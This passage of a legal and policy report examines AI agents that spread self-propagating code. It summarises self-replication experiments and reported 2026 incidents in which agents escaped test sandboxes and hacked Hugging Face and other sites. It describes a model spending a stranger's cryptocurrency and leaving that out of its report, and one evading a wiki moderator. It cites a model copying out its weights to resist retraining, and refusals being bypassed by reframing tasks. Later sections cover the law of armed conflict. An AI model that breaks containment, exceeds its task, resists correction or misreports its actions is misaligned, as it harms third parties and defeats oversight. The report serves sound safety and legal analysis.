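# Legal and normative limits on AI agents releasing self-propagating code

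## What is self-propagating code, and who releases it when an AI agent does?

Self-propagating code, commonly called a worm, is software that copies itself from one computer to the next without a person acting at each step. The Morris worm jammed thousands of computers in 1988, before the web existed. For most of the time since, a worm could do only what its author had written into it. AI agents have changed that. They are systems built on an AI model that plan and carry out many steps using software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. An agent can look for weaknesses in a computer, break in and install a copy of itself there. The law on harmful code developed around people who give orders and people who carry them out, so when an agent spreads such code, it matters who gave the order, if anyone did.

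### How a worm spreads

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues divide a worm's work into discovery, exploitation and replication. The worm scans the network for machines it can reach and checks what software each one runs. It breaks into one, usually through a flaw in that software. Then it copies itself to the new machine and starts the copy, which repeats the process. If every copy infects two more machines, the tenth round alone adds 1,024, with no further action by the person who started the worm and at almost no extra cost to them.

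WannaCry, a 2017 worm, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Like every worm of its time, it carried a fixed set of methods for breaking into systems, chosen beforehand by its makers. A patch (a software update that closes a flaw) had been available for months, and installing it was enough to interrupt the spread.

People often say "virus" when they mean a worm. According to Souppaya and Scarfone (2013), in *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, a virus inserts copies of itself into other programs or files and often runs only when somebody opens one. A worm is self-contained and usually runs itself, whether it enters through a flaw in a network service or mails itself out. The glossary of the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online reference work for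 lawyers, makes the same distinction. Souppaya and Scarfone also noted that many, if not most, harmful programs already mixed several methods in 2013, and they advised organisations not to spend much time sorting them. For legal purposes, the useful test is whether the program needs a person at each step to spread.

An intrusion steered by a person depends on that person to pick an organisation, try something, read the result and decide what to try next. The intruder may leave a backdoor, a program that listens for further commands, but a backdoor cannot infect the next machine by itself. Skilled teams can tailor this kind of attack to almost any target, though Guan and colleagues point out that the time and labour it takes have kept it mostly to valuable ones. A worm reaches far more machines and keeps spreading after its author stops working. The author can build in a kill switch, which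 the Cyber Law Toolkit defines as a mechanism that disables the code after a set time or on a remote signal, but a worm need not have one.

### What an AI agent adds

The model inside an AI agent is usually a large language model, a program that has been trained on huge amounts of text and can write prose, computer code and commands. On its own, the model only produces text. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model together with "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. The scaffolding, which many researchers call a harness, runs the command the model writes, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step. This repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out.

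The amount of work people leave to AI varies a lot. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* distinguishes AI systems that mainly assist a human operator from those that plan and execute an operation from start to finish. A hacker who asks a chatbot to draft a deceptive email still directs the operation, while one who gives an agent the name of a bank and comes back a week later directs little or none of it.

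An adaptive worm is driven by an AI model that works out a new way into each machine it meets. Guan and colleagues contrast the *encoded* logic of a traditional worm, whose attack steps are fixed, with *generated* logic, which the model composes during the attack. The model examines what the machine runs, writes a plan and tries it. If the plan fails, the model uses what it learned from the failure to write another. The worm may enter one computer through an unpatched flaw and another through a carelessly stored password, so a patch closes one route and leaves the others open.

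The agent also picks which machine to attack next. In the worm that Guan and colleagues built, the agent starts with no information about the network's layout, the operating systems on it or their weaknesses. Whoever launches such a worm chooses a starting point and a goal but cannot list in advance the computers it will enter.

All this reasoning needs a model, and somebody has to run it. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers and takes requests over the internet, so it can refuse a request or cut off a customer. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot switch it off. The weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model with ordinary software and strong enough hardware. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues,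 2026) describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after release, and the built-in safeguards as relatively easy to remove. It puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability.

A worm can run an open-weight model on the computers it infects. When Guan and colleagues' worm takes over a computer with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs AI models, it installs the model there. Copies on weaker devices send their queries to these computers, and if one drops out, the queries go to another. The worm therefore doesn't depend on a company account that could be closed or a central computer that could be seized.

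### What the copies contain

A traditional worm copies only code. An AI agent can release one by writing or obtaining the program and starting it, after which the program needs no AI. The copies that an adaptive worm puts on weak devices also contain no model, but they can no longer adapt if they lose contact with a machine that has one.

Copying the model as well requires more data and hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that must be transferred: the weights, the harness and the prompt, which is the written instruction that tells the agent what to do. For the largest model they tested, the weights came to about 119 gigabytes, and the receiving machine needed GPUs with enough memory to run them. Once the transfer is complete, the copy depends on nothing outside itself. A model can also break into a machine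 and install a different model there. Closed models cannot send their own weights, so when Air and colleagues tested closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, they gave them the files of Qwen, an open-weight model, to install on the target.

A third kind is a self-copying instruction that spreads between AI assistants that read each other's messages. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe one in *AgentWorm*. An assistant reads a message, writes the instruction it contains into its own settings file, obeys it every time it restarts, and passes it on to other assistants in shared chats. The instruction travels as text or a link to text. The attacker doesn't need a conventional software flaw or access to the model's weights, because the assistant does not reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from a stranger's. Zhang and colleagues call this a worm, and it does spread without a person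 acting at each step. But it resides in the assistants, whereas the other two kinds reside in the computers, and Air and colleagues treat it as a separate threat from a model that copies itself.

### Three kinds of release

Self-propagating code is the same technology whoever uses it. Its legal treatment depends on who released it and on what instructions, and the cases fall into three groups on that basis.

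In a **state release**, a state body deploys an AI agent that spreads code as part of an operation. During a war, for example, a military cyber unit might order an agent to disable the computers that run the enemy's fuel depots and might let it copy itself through the depot network. States have an interest in such tools. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, which Just Security quotes, the US promises to use agentic AI for "network defense and disruption".

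In a **malicious private release**, a criminal or other private person directs an AI agent to spread code. For example, an extortion gang might download an open-weight model and tell it to encrypt the files of every clinic it can reach and leave a ransom note.

In an **unordered release**, an AI agent spreads code even though nobody told it to. For example, a software company might test an agent's hacking skill on a closed practice network, unaware that somebody has left a connection to the outside open. Looking for a way to finish its exercise, the agent goes through that connection and installs copies of itself on a supplier's servers. NIST lists a risk of this general kind separately from hijacking and sabotage, in which a model that nobody has tampered with still threatens other systems because it games its task or pursues a goal its makers did not intend.

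Who releases the code depends on what a person told the agent to do. If a state deliberately launches a worm that spreads further than intended, it is still a state release, because someone ordered the spreading. If a gang orders a break-in at one firm and the agent decides by itself to copy itself across the firm's customers, the gang ordered only the break-in. Such mixed cases can also arise with states. Just Security describes operators who lose control of an agent after deploying it, through a design flaw, an adversary's interference or unforeseen interactions between several agents.

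An AI agent cannot be held legally responsible in any of these cases because it is not a legal person. It has no assets to pay damages with, and it cannot serve a sentence or join a treaty. The Cyber Law Toolkit defines a "software agent" as a process that performs tasks "on behalf of a human user", even where it operates autonomously. Every legal rule about a release must therefore apply to a human being, a company or a state. Several parties may be candidates at once, such as the person who typed the instruction, the firm that ran the agent and the developer that trained the model.

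### Which rules bind whom

Rules about cyber operations differ in who made them and whether they are binding. Treaties bind the states that have joined them. Customary international law, which grows out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, binds all states except possibly those that have persistently objected to the rule. Few treaties deal directly with cyber operations, and those are narrow. Customary rules specific to cyber operations are hard to identify because states keep most of their operations secret and seldom say in public what they think the law is. So lawyers mostly work out how general rules, many of them older than the internet, apply to code.

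The best-known attempt at this is the Tallinn Manual, a restatement of existing law by independent experts. In 2009 the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training institution in Tallinn, invited a group of lawyers to examine how existing law applies to cyber warfare. Jensen (2018), in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, connects the project with a major cyber incident in Estonia in 2007. The first edition, published in 2013, covers the use of force and armed conflict. The second, published in 2017, adds the law of peacetime. Michael Schmitt, of the US Naval War College and the University of Exeter, directed the work, and Liis Vihul was managing editor, according to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page. Defense Daily reported that 19 experts worked on the second edition.

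*Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* does not bind states. In the introduction, Schmitt presents it as the opinion of two groups of experts acting in a personal capacity, not the view of NATO, the Centre or any government. The experts set out to state the law as it stood in June 2016, not as they thought it should become. Delegations from more than 50 states and international organisations unofficially discussed drafts of the second edition in The Hague. The experts agreed that it is states that make international law and interpret it with authority.

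A Tallinn rule may say less than most of the experts who wrote it believed, because a rule went in only if the whole group responsible for it agreed. Disagreements went into the commentary. Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* gives the example of Rule 92, which covers what counts as an attack. Its text keeps to the view that all the experts shared, although a majority would also have counted the need to replace physical components as damage. A further edition, Tallinn Manual 3.0, is in preparation, with Marko Milanovic of the University of Reading as co-general editor, according to Just Security's author page *Marko Milanovic*.

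States have also begun to publish their own readings of the law, which carry more weight than any expert's opinion. ComplexDiscovery reported that 17 NATO members had issued national positions on international law in cyberspace by early 2026. Ten more had only the European Union's common position, and five had neither.

Voluntary norms are standards of conduct that states say they will follow without making them law. A familiar example is the norm against attacking critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply. Just Security's article urges states to affirm that such norms also cover autonomous cyber agents. A state that breaks a voluntary norm may face protest and lose standing, but it is not legally liable for that alone. The same act may also break a treaty or a customary rule. Much of the discussion happens at the United Nations, where a working group on the security of information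 technology finished in July 2025 and handed over to a permanent body, the Global Mechanism.

Prosecutors and injured businesses can use national law against a person or a company. It includes criminal statutes on breaking into computers and civil rules on paying for harm, and it differs from country to country. The extortion gang and the testing company in the examples above would have to deal with national law first. The Tallinn Manual would give them little guidance because it does not cover national law.

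## Can AI agents spread code by themselves, and have any done so outside a laboratory?

AI agents have spread code from machine to machine by themselves in several experiments, all on equipment researchers set up for the purpose. In 2026, agents also broke into real organisations without being told to. The known cases are intrusions, in which agents entered systems, took data and misused accounts. A worm must also leave behind a copy that carries on by itself.

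In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering the parts of self-replication, such as obtaining resources, taking a model's weights and installing a copy elsewhere. They judged that the models posed no credible threat yet, but the models succeeded at many of the parts and were improving fast. The experiments of 2026 combined the parts, which RepliBench scores separately.

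### A worm on a closed network

The adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues built used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single data-centre GPU. The team released it into an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines (computers simulated in software), including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and simple connected devices. They planted at least one weakness in every machine. Some were published software flaws and others were careless mistakes, such as a default password. The team ran the experiment 15 times, each time starting one copy of the worm and leaving it alone for seven days.

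On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 of the 33 machines and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4. Copies made further copies for 5.1 generations on average, and seven in the longest chains. The worm took about five days to reach half the network. It was much slower than a traditional worm, which replays a fixed attack, because it needed hundreds of queries to its model for each target.

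Single attempts often failed. The worm identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts and gained administrator control in 44%. About two-thirds of the failed break-ins came from faulty attack code rather than a wrong plan. Repeated attempts made up for this, because when one copy gave up on a machine, another tried it with a fresh line of reasoning, and the copies shared any passwords they found. Once the worm controlled a machine, it copied itself there 88% of the time. The model made so many mistakes when installing software that Guan and colleagues wrote installation tools for this step and left the model to handle any problems.

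Three additional machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm could look up the advisories, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Defenders might have days to install a patch against a worm that can use new advisories, while WannaCry's victims had months.

The test network was easy to attack because it had no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection, every machine could reach every other, and none was well secured. The worm also did not conceal its activity. It reused stolen passwords across many machines and sent regular signals that a monitoring system could detect, although Guan and colleagues warn that a real attacker could instruct the same model to hide its traffic.

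The 15 main runs did not test whether the worm could install its own model and so run on the computing power of the machines it infects, because a shared pool of GPUs answered all its queries. Guan and colleagues tested installation separately, on machines with GPUs attached, and the full installation worked in 68.8% of 32 attempts. They accept that the spreading times in the main runs may be optimistic. How far the worm would spread on a defended network is an open question.

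### Models that carry their own weights

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the more demanding task of copying a whole model. In a single written instruction, they told an agent to break into a named server, get the login details stored there, and install a working model and harness on it. The server had suitable GPUs and ran a web application in which the researchers had planted one easily exploited weakness. They counted a run as a success only if the newly installed model answered queries. The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen's weights rather than their own.

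| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
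| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The last column excludes runs in which the model refused the task, which makes a large difference for some models. Qwen3.5-122B made nine copies in 124 runs, or 7%, when refusals are included. But refusals are a weak barrier, because Air and colleagues found that they were inconsistent and that presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation could get round them. Claude's rate rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have built stronger models since.

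Air and colleagues also tested whether a model could spread through a chain of machines. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It broke into the second machine, copied its weights and harness there, passed on the instruction and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth. Each break-in used a different kind of weakness. The researchers stopped the experiment after these three hops, which took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

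That was one demonstration, and such chains usually fail. In repeated trials with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% on the first hop, 9% on the second and 6% on the third, and the model again never refused. Multiplying these rates gives about a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing all three hops if the agent has one attempt at each machine. A real worm could try again, as Guan and colleagues' worm did.

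The servers were also easier to attack than most real ones because they had no web application firewall or intrusion detection, and the application stored login details for the whole machine, which real applications rarely do. The instruction named the target, so the agent never had to search the internet for a vulnerable server with a large enough GPU. Air and colleagues think that search is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The copying is also conspicuous, because it involves a very large file transfer followed by heavy GPU use. But companies that work with AI move such files all the time, and each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion.

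Outside experts urged calm. Those quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar hacking techniques than about an AI getting out of control. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly said the test environments were weakly defended. As of May 2026, no AI agent was known to have spread code by itself outside a laboratory.

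### Small models on household devices

The need for a powerful GPU limits where a model can copy itself. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, examined whether smaller models could copy themselves without one. They considered internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes. People own millions of these, and many are poorly secured.

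A model must first be able to run on such hardware. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) across 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, so each ran a piece. The setup worked, but it was slow. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives the speed as 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of one. At that speed, writing a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes.

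The next step is setting up a model on an unfamiliar device, and small models are already fairly good at it. Zhou and Freeman tried nine types of hardware, and a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of them. Nolan reports that when small models left later copies notes on what they had learned, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

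To test the full sequence, the researchers put a worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, with instructions to find the others, copy itself across and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them, so those small enough for cheap devices could not yet complete the whole process. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think that small self-copying models may be possible soon after.

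They expect the number of devices infected by such a worm to double every few days. If it doubled every three days and nothing stopped the worm, one infected device would become about 1,000 in a month and about a million in two months. Defenders would have time to react, but there would be no central point they could shut down.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, rejected the study's headline claim. In remarks that Nolan quotes, he objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the target machines were "deliberately left unauthenticated", so no password was needed. Reuters also described the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed, in *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Zhou and Freeman concede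 the point about access. According to Saxton, they call the results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

The lack of a password is a serious weakness in the evidence, because breaking into machines is much of what a worm has to do. The instruction to spread is a weaker objection for malicious releases, since a criminal who wants a worm will give that instruction, but it is a much stronger objection to any claim that a model would spread code unprompted.

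### Would an agent spread without an order?

In all three experiments, people directed the agents to spread. Air and colleagues distinguish between capability, which is whether a system can copy itself if it tries, and propensity, which is whether it tries. An agent would need both to release self-propagating code without being ordered to.

Evidence on whether models will try to replicate themselves is mixed, and there is less of it than evidence on whether they can. According to Air and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw its measure of self-replication ability rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations over that period. Other researchers have set up conditions that led models to try. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), also cited by Air and colleagues, more than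 half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a group of servers and came under operational pressure. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group.

Those results come from situations designed to draw out the behaviour. In the incidents of 2026, which nobody designed, the agents broke into other people's systems while working on some other task.

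### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best documented case took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two models could find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research model that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI ran them as agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the open internet, and switched off certain safeguards to measure their full ability. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the intrusion as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

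The trouble had begun two months earlier, during training on much more ordinary tasks. On 8 May an agent needed files from the internet to complete a spreadsheet, but it had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through an internal service that supplies agents with software packages, failed, and left a file there. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note on the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and eventually they were using the service as a message board.

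In late June, agents doing a hacking test took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the volume of activity brought the service down. OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

From 8 July, agents reached the internet through another, previously unknown flaw. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was a likely place to find material for the test. One agent found 14 users' login credentials in a public dataset and posted them on a new message board. Agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to gain further access. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on its production servers, took full control of at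 least one production machine, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also exploited one other outside service.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose models were behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. On 21 July it made its part public and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to ABC7 New York's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026). Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's side.

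OpenAI had ordered a hacking test inside a sandbox, not an attack on another company. The steps described above were an unordered intrusion but not an unordered release, because none of them left a copy of an agent or its model on Hugging Face's machines to continue on its own. In an unrelated run on 26 May, an agent used an exposed credential to set up a small program for relaying web traffic on Hugging Face's hosting service. This came somewhat closer to a release because the agent put software on another company's computers without an order, but a relay does not copy itself.

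Techniques did spread between agents in separate tests, which reproduced one another's methods and reused credentials from the message board. OpenAI had also trained the research model during the weeks when the first board existed, and agents running on that model built the second board after OpenAI shut down the first. Blocking the known weak points delayed the agents by about a day.

### The other incidents of 2026

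On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to organisations it did not name, Common Dreams reported. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulated environment with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the partner that ran the tests, the environment was online, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. As in the OpenAI case, the safeguards that protect the public versions were off. The reported harm is unauthorised access, not the spread of a program.

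This case differs from OpenAI's in what the instructions covered. Anthropic told the models to hack but described the setting incorrectly, so they attacked real targets. OpenAI's agents left an environment that was meant to contain them. This difference will matter in deciding who was careless and what they were careless about.

Several other incidents began during routine work. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the research organisation Transluce found OpenAI's agents had probed data providers for weaknesses while fetching public information. Australia disclosed that one agent had reached non-public government information. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) lists a US data site and the University of New Mexico among the other targets. The New York Times counted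 at least four additional incidents in which agents hacked or tried to break into government and university websites without being told to, as quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026).

Further details came out in October. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, reported that models told to look up public data had forged access tokens and taken non-public records from live systems. Another model, which had no funds for a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. These cases involve data theft and misuse of someone else's account, and the models' instructions had nothing to do with hacking.

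*OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months and evaded the moderator's attempts to remove them. The posts kept coming back, but only on that one site, so they persisted without spreading from computer to computer.

People have also deliberately used agents to break into computer systems. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which an agent based on Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operations. Human operators stepped in at only four to six decision points in each campaign.

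The laboratory worms spread because people told them to. The agents outside the laboratory broke into systems without instructions but, as far as is known, did not then copy themselves. There is now solid evidence both that agents can spread code and that they can break in without being told to. It is therefore plausible that an agent could release self-propagating code without instructions, but this is still a forecast.

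### Targets, off switches and human control

Three facts from these experiments and incidents matter most for the law. First, the person who starts an agent may not be able to say which computers it will enter. Guan and colleagues' worm began each run from a single machine on the same kind of network, yet its routes and the number of machines it took over varied. Nobody at OpenAI picked Hugging Face as a target. Guan and colleagues suggest that a state wanting precision could in principle combine the same abilities with a way of selecting targets, though their own worm's goal was to take over as many machines as it could.

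The second is the lack of a central off switch, which depends on where the model runs. OpenAI's agents ran on the company's own systems, so it could cut them off once it understood what was happening. Nobody can centrally shut down a worm that runs an open-weight model on infected machines, and Guan and colleagues warn that surviving copies can infect cleaned machines again.

A kill switch inside the worm may not work either. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, the agent on several occasions rewrote its own code after a failed attempt. The researchers therefore put their containment in the software that ran the virtual machines, where the agent could not reach it. An attacker releasing a worm outside a laboratory has no such outer layer, and the agent could rewrite a stop date or a list of permitted targets written into the worm.

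The third is that no person acts at each step. Palisade's chain crossed three continents on one instruction, in less time than many organisations would need to notice the first break-in. Even people who are watching may not recognise what is happening, like the staff who let OpenAI's June test continue. In all these cases, people made most of their decisions beforehand, when they chose which model to run, what to tell it to do, which safeguards to switch off, and what to connect the test network to.

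## Which international law governs a release, in peace and in war?

The best-known legal limits on harming civilians in war are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality bans an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both belong to the law of armed conflict, the rules on how wars may be fought. They apply to a release only if it is connected with an armed conflict and counts as an attack in the legal sense, so they cover only a small part of what AI agents might release. Outside armed conflict, other rules protect states from one another, but they bind only states.

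### Is there an armed conflict?

NATO CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013) discusses these tests one by one. The 2017 edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, kept the rules on armed conflict with some changes and states that they still represent the views of the first group of experts. That group agreed unanimously that the law of armed conflict covers cyber operations if an armed conflict exists. The law did not apply to the persistent cyber operations against Estonia in 2007 because the situation never amounted to an armed conflict. It did apply to the cyber operations in the 2008 war between Georgia and Russia because they furthered that war.

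An international armed conflict exists when two or more states engage in hostilities. This is a question of fact, so a government cannot avoid the law by denying that it is at war. The experts thought cyber operations alone could start such a conflict, but they disagreed about how much violence it takes. In its commentary on the 1949 Geneva Conventions, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that any dispute between states that brings in their armed forces is enough. On that view, a cyber operation that starts a fire at a small military installation would begin an armed conflict. Others require violence that is more extensive, longer or more intense, and point to border clashes that states did not treat as wars. The experts advised treating the threshold as fairly low, but they could not agree on whether it was met by Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that had physically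 damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant.

A state can also become a party to a conflict through a group it controls. If a state has "overall control" of an organised group of hackers who do serious physical damage in another state, the two states are in an international armed conflict, even if the controlling state never chose the individual targets. A state does not become a party merely by supplying rebels with attack tools.

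A non-international armed conflict is one between a government and an organised armed group, or between such groups. The violence must be protracted and reach a certain intensity, and the group must have a command structure and be able to sustain military operations. Cyber operations alone will rarely meet this test. The experts excluded network intrusions, data theft and even large-scale destruction of data, along with sporadic incidents that cause physical damage or injury. Attacks by private individuals are not enough, and small groups of hackers are unlikely to be organised enough. Most of the experts accepted that a group whose members never meet in person could qualify if, for example, its leaders allocate targets, share tools and assess the damage. People who independently take tools and a list of targets from the same website do not form such a group.

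AI agents could make this test harder to apply. An adaptive worm might give three people the reach of a large organisation, and its copies can share passwords and retry machines that other copies failed to infect, which resembles the coordination the experts described. But the experts had in mind groups of people under a command structure, so the copies would probably not count as members of the group.

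### Is the release connected with the conflict?

The experts agreed that the law of armed conflict applies to an operation only if it has some link with the conflict, but they differed over what kind. Some thought the law governs any cyber activity by one party against its opponent, while others thought the activity must also be meant to contribute to the military effort. In their example, a trade ministry steals commercial secrets from a company in an enemy state, which the law would govern only on the first view. They all agreed that the law does not cover private activity unrelated to the conflict. It therefore does not cover a gang whose worm encrypts clinics in a country at war if the gang only wants ransom.

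A private person who releases a worm to help one side may count as a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities. Most of the experts took this view of "patriotic hackers" who attack enemy forces on their own initiative. The enemy may lawfully target such people for as long as they are taking part. It may also prosecute them, because they usually lack the immunity that soldiers have for lawful acts of war.

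The end of that participation is harder to identify when an agent keeps working after its user has stopped. In the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), Klaudia Klonowska reports that most scholars at a workshop thought a person who no longer controls or oversees an AI tool is no longer participating. They compared this to a civilian who has finished planting a bomb, and made an exception for someone likely to participate again. On this view, a worm could keep doing damage for months after the person who released it had regained protection from attack.

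The two views of the link also lead to different results if an army deploys an agent to watch enemy networks and the agent starts copying itself through them without an order. The first view covers the copying if the agent's conduct counts as the army's. The second is difficult to apply because nobody intended the copying to help the war effort. The experts' commentary on the rule does not discuss such a case.

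### When is an operation an attack?

In war, the principle of distinction prohibits operations against civilians only if those operations are attacks. An army may, for example, email enemy civilians to urge surrender. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks in Article 49(1) as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether offensive or defensive. The Tallinn Manual adapts this definition in Rule 30 of its first edition, which became Rule 92 in the second. Under that rule, an offensive or defensive cyber operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects.

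An operation counts as an attack if it has violent consequences, whatever means it uses, though trivial damage is not enough. Chemical weapons usually have no kinetic effect on their target, yet everyone agrees that using them is an attack. The harm can also occur far from the computer that the code enters. If an operation makes a dam release its water, the destruction downstream makes it an attack even if the control system is undamaged.

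Several of the experts' finer points matter for worms:

- **Delayed effects.** Malicious code that will cause such harm later is an attack as soon as somebody plants it, by analogy with laying land mines. Some of the experts would wait until the code activates.
- **Failed attacks.** An operation that antivirus software stops is still an attack if it would probably have caused the harm otherwise.
- **Side effects.** An operation that does no such harm to its target is an attack if it foreseeably does that harm elsewhere.
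- **Unwitting carriers.** Someone who unknowingly forwards an infected email has not carried out an attack, but the original sender has. By the same reasoning, people whose computers pass on a worm without their knowledge are not attackers.

### Is a computer damaged if it only stops working?

Most malicious code breaks nothing physically, so the experts debated at length whether making an object stop working counts as damage. Some thought it never does. Most thought it does if restoring the object requires new physical parts, but they disagreed about cases where reinstalling the operating system is enough. A few experts went further and counted any loss of use, including one the owner can reverse by restoring data.

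States also disagree about what counts as an attack. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* lists Denmark, Israel and Peru as requiring physical damage, and Bolivia, Ecuador, France, Germany, Guatemala, Japan and New Zealand as accepting that disabling a target can be enough. The table applies these views to four things a worm might do.

| What the worm does | What restores the machine | Who would count this as damage |
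|---|---|---|
| Ruins a component | A new part | Most of the Tallinn experts |
| Erases the operating system | Reinstallation | Part of that majority, and France |
| Encrypts the files | Restored data | A few of the experts, and Costa Rica |
| Copies itself and leaves the machine working | Nothing | None of these |

Israel argues that the legal meaning of "attack" has always required physical damage, which is why some forms of electronic warfare and economic sanctions have never counted as attacks. Ireland replies that, on this reading, an operation that disables a civilian electricity or banking network might escape the essential rules that protect civilians. The ICRC similarly sees no reason to treat a computer disabled by code differently from one disabled by force. This wider reading fits the purpose of the law better, since a hospital that loses its computers faces much the same problems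 whatever disabled them. But states disagree too deeply for either reading to count as settled law.

The United States uses a different test, according to Emily Bobenrieth's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2025). Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, the test is whether the effects would count as a use of force if traditional physical means had caused them. The expert panel she reports on thought AI's involvement might make no difference to whether something is an attack, because every definition depends on the consequences.

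Spreading alone is therefore usually not an attack. Guan and colleagues' worm took control of machines and ran on them, but a machine that keeps working has lost no function. Its owner might well reinstall the operating system, but only to remove the worm, since the machine still works. Germany and Costa Rica both define attack broadly, yet they exclude mere intrusion and the copying of data. Whether a release is an attack depends on what the worm does after it arrives and what side effects its operators could foresee.

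### Is data an object?

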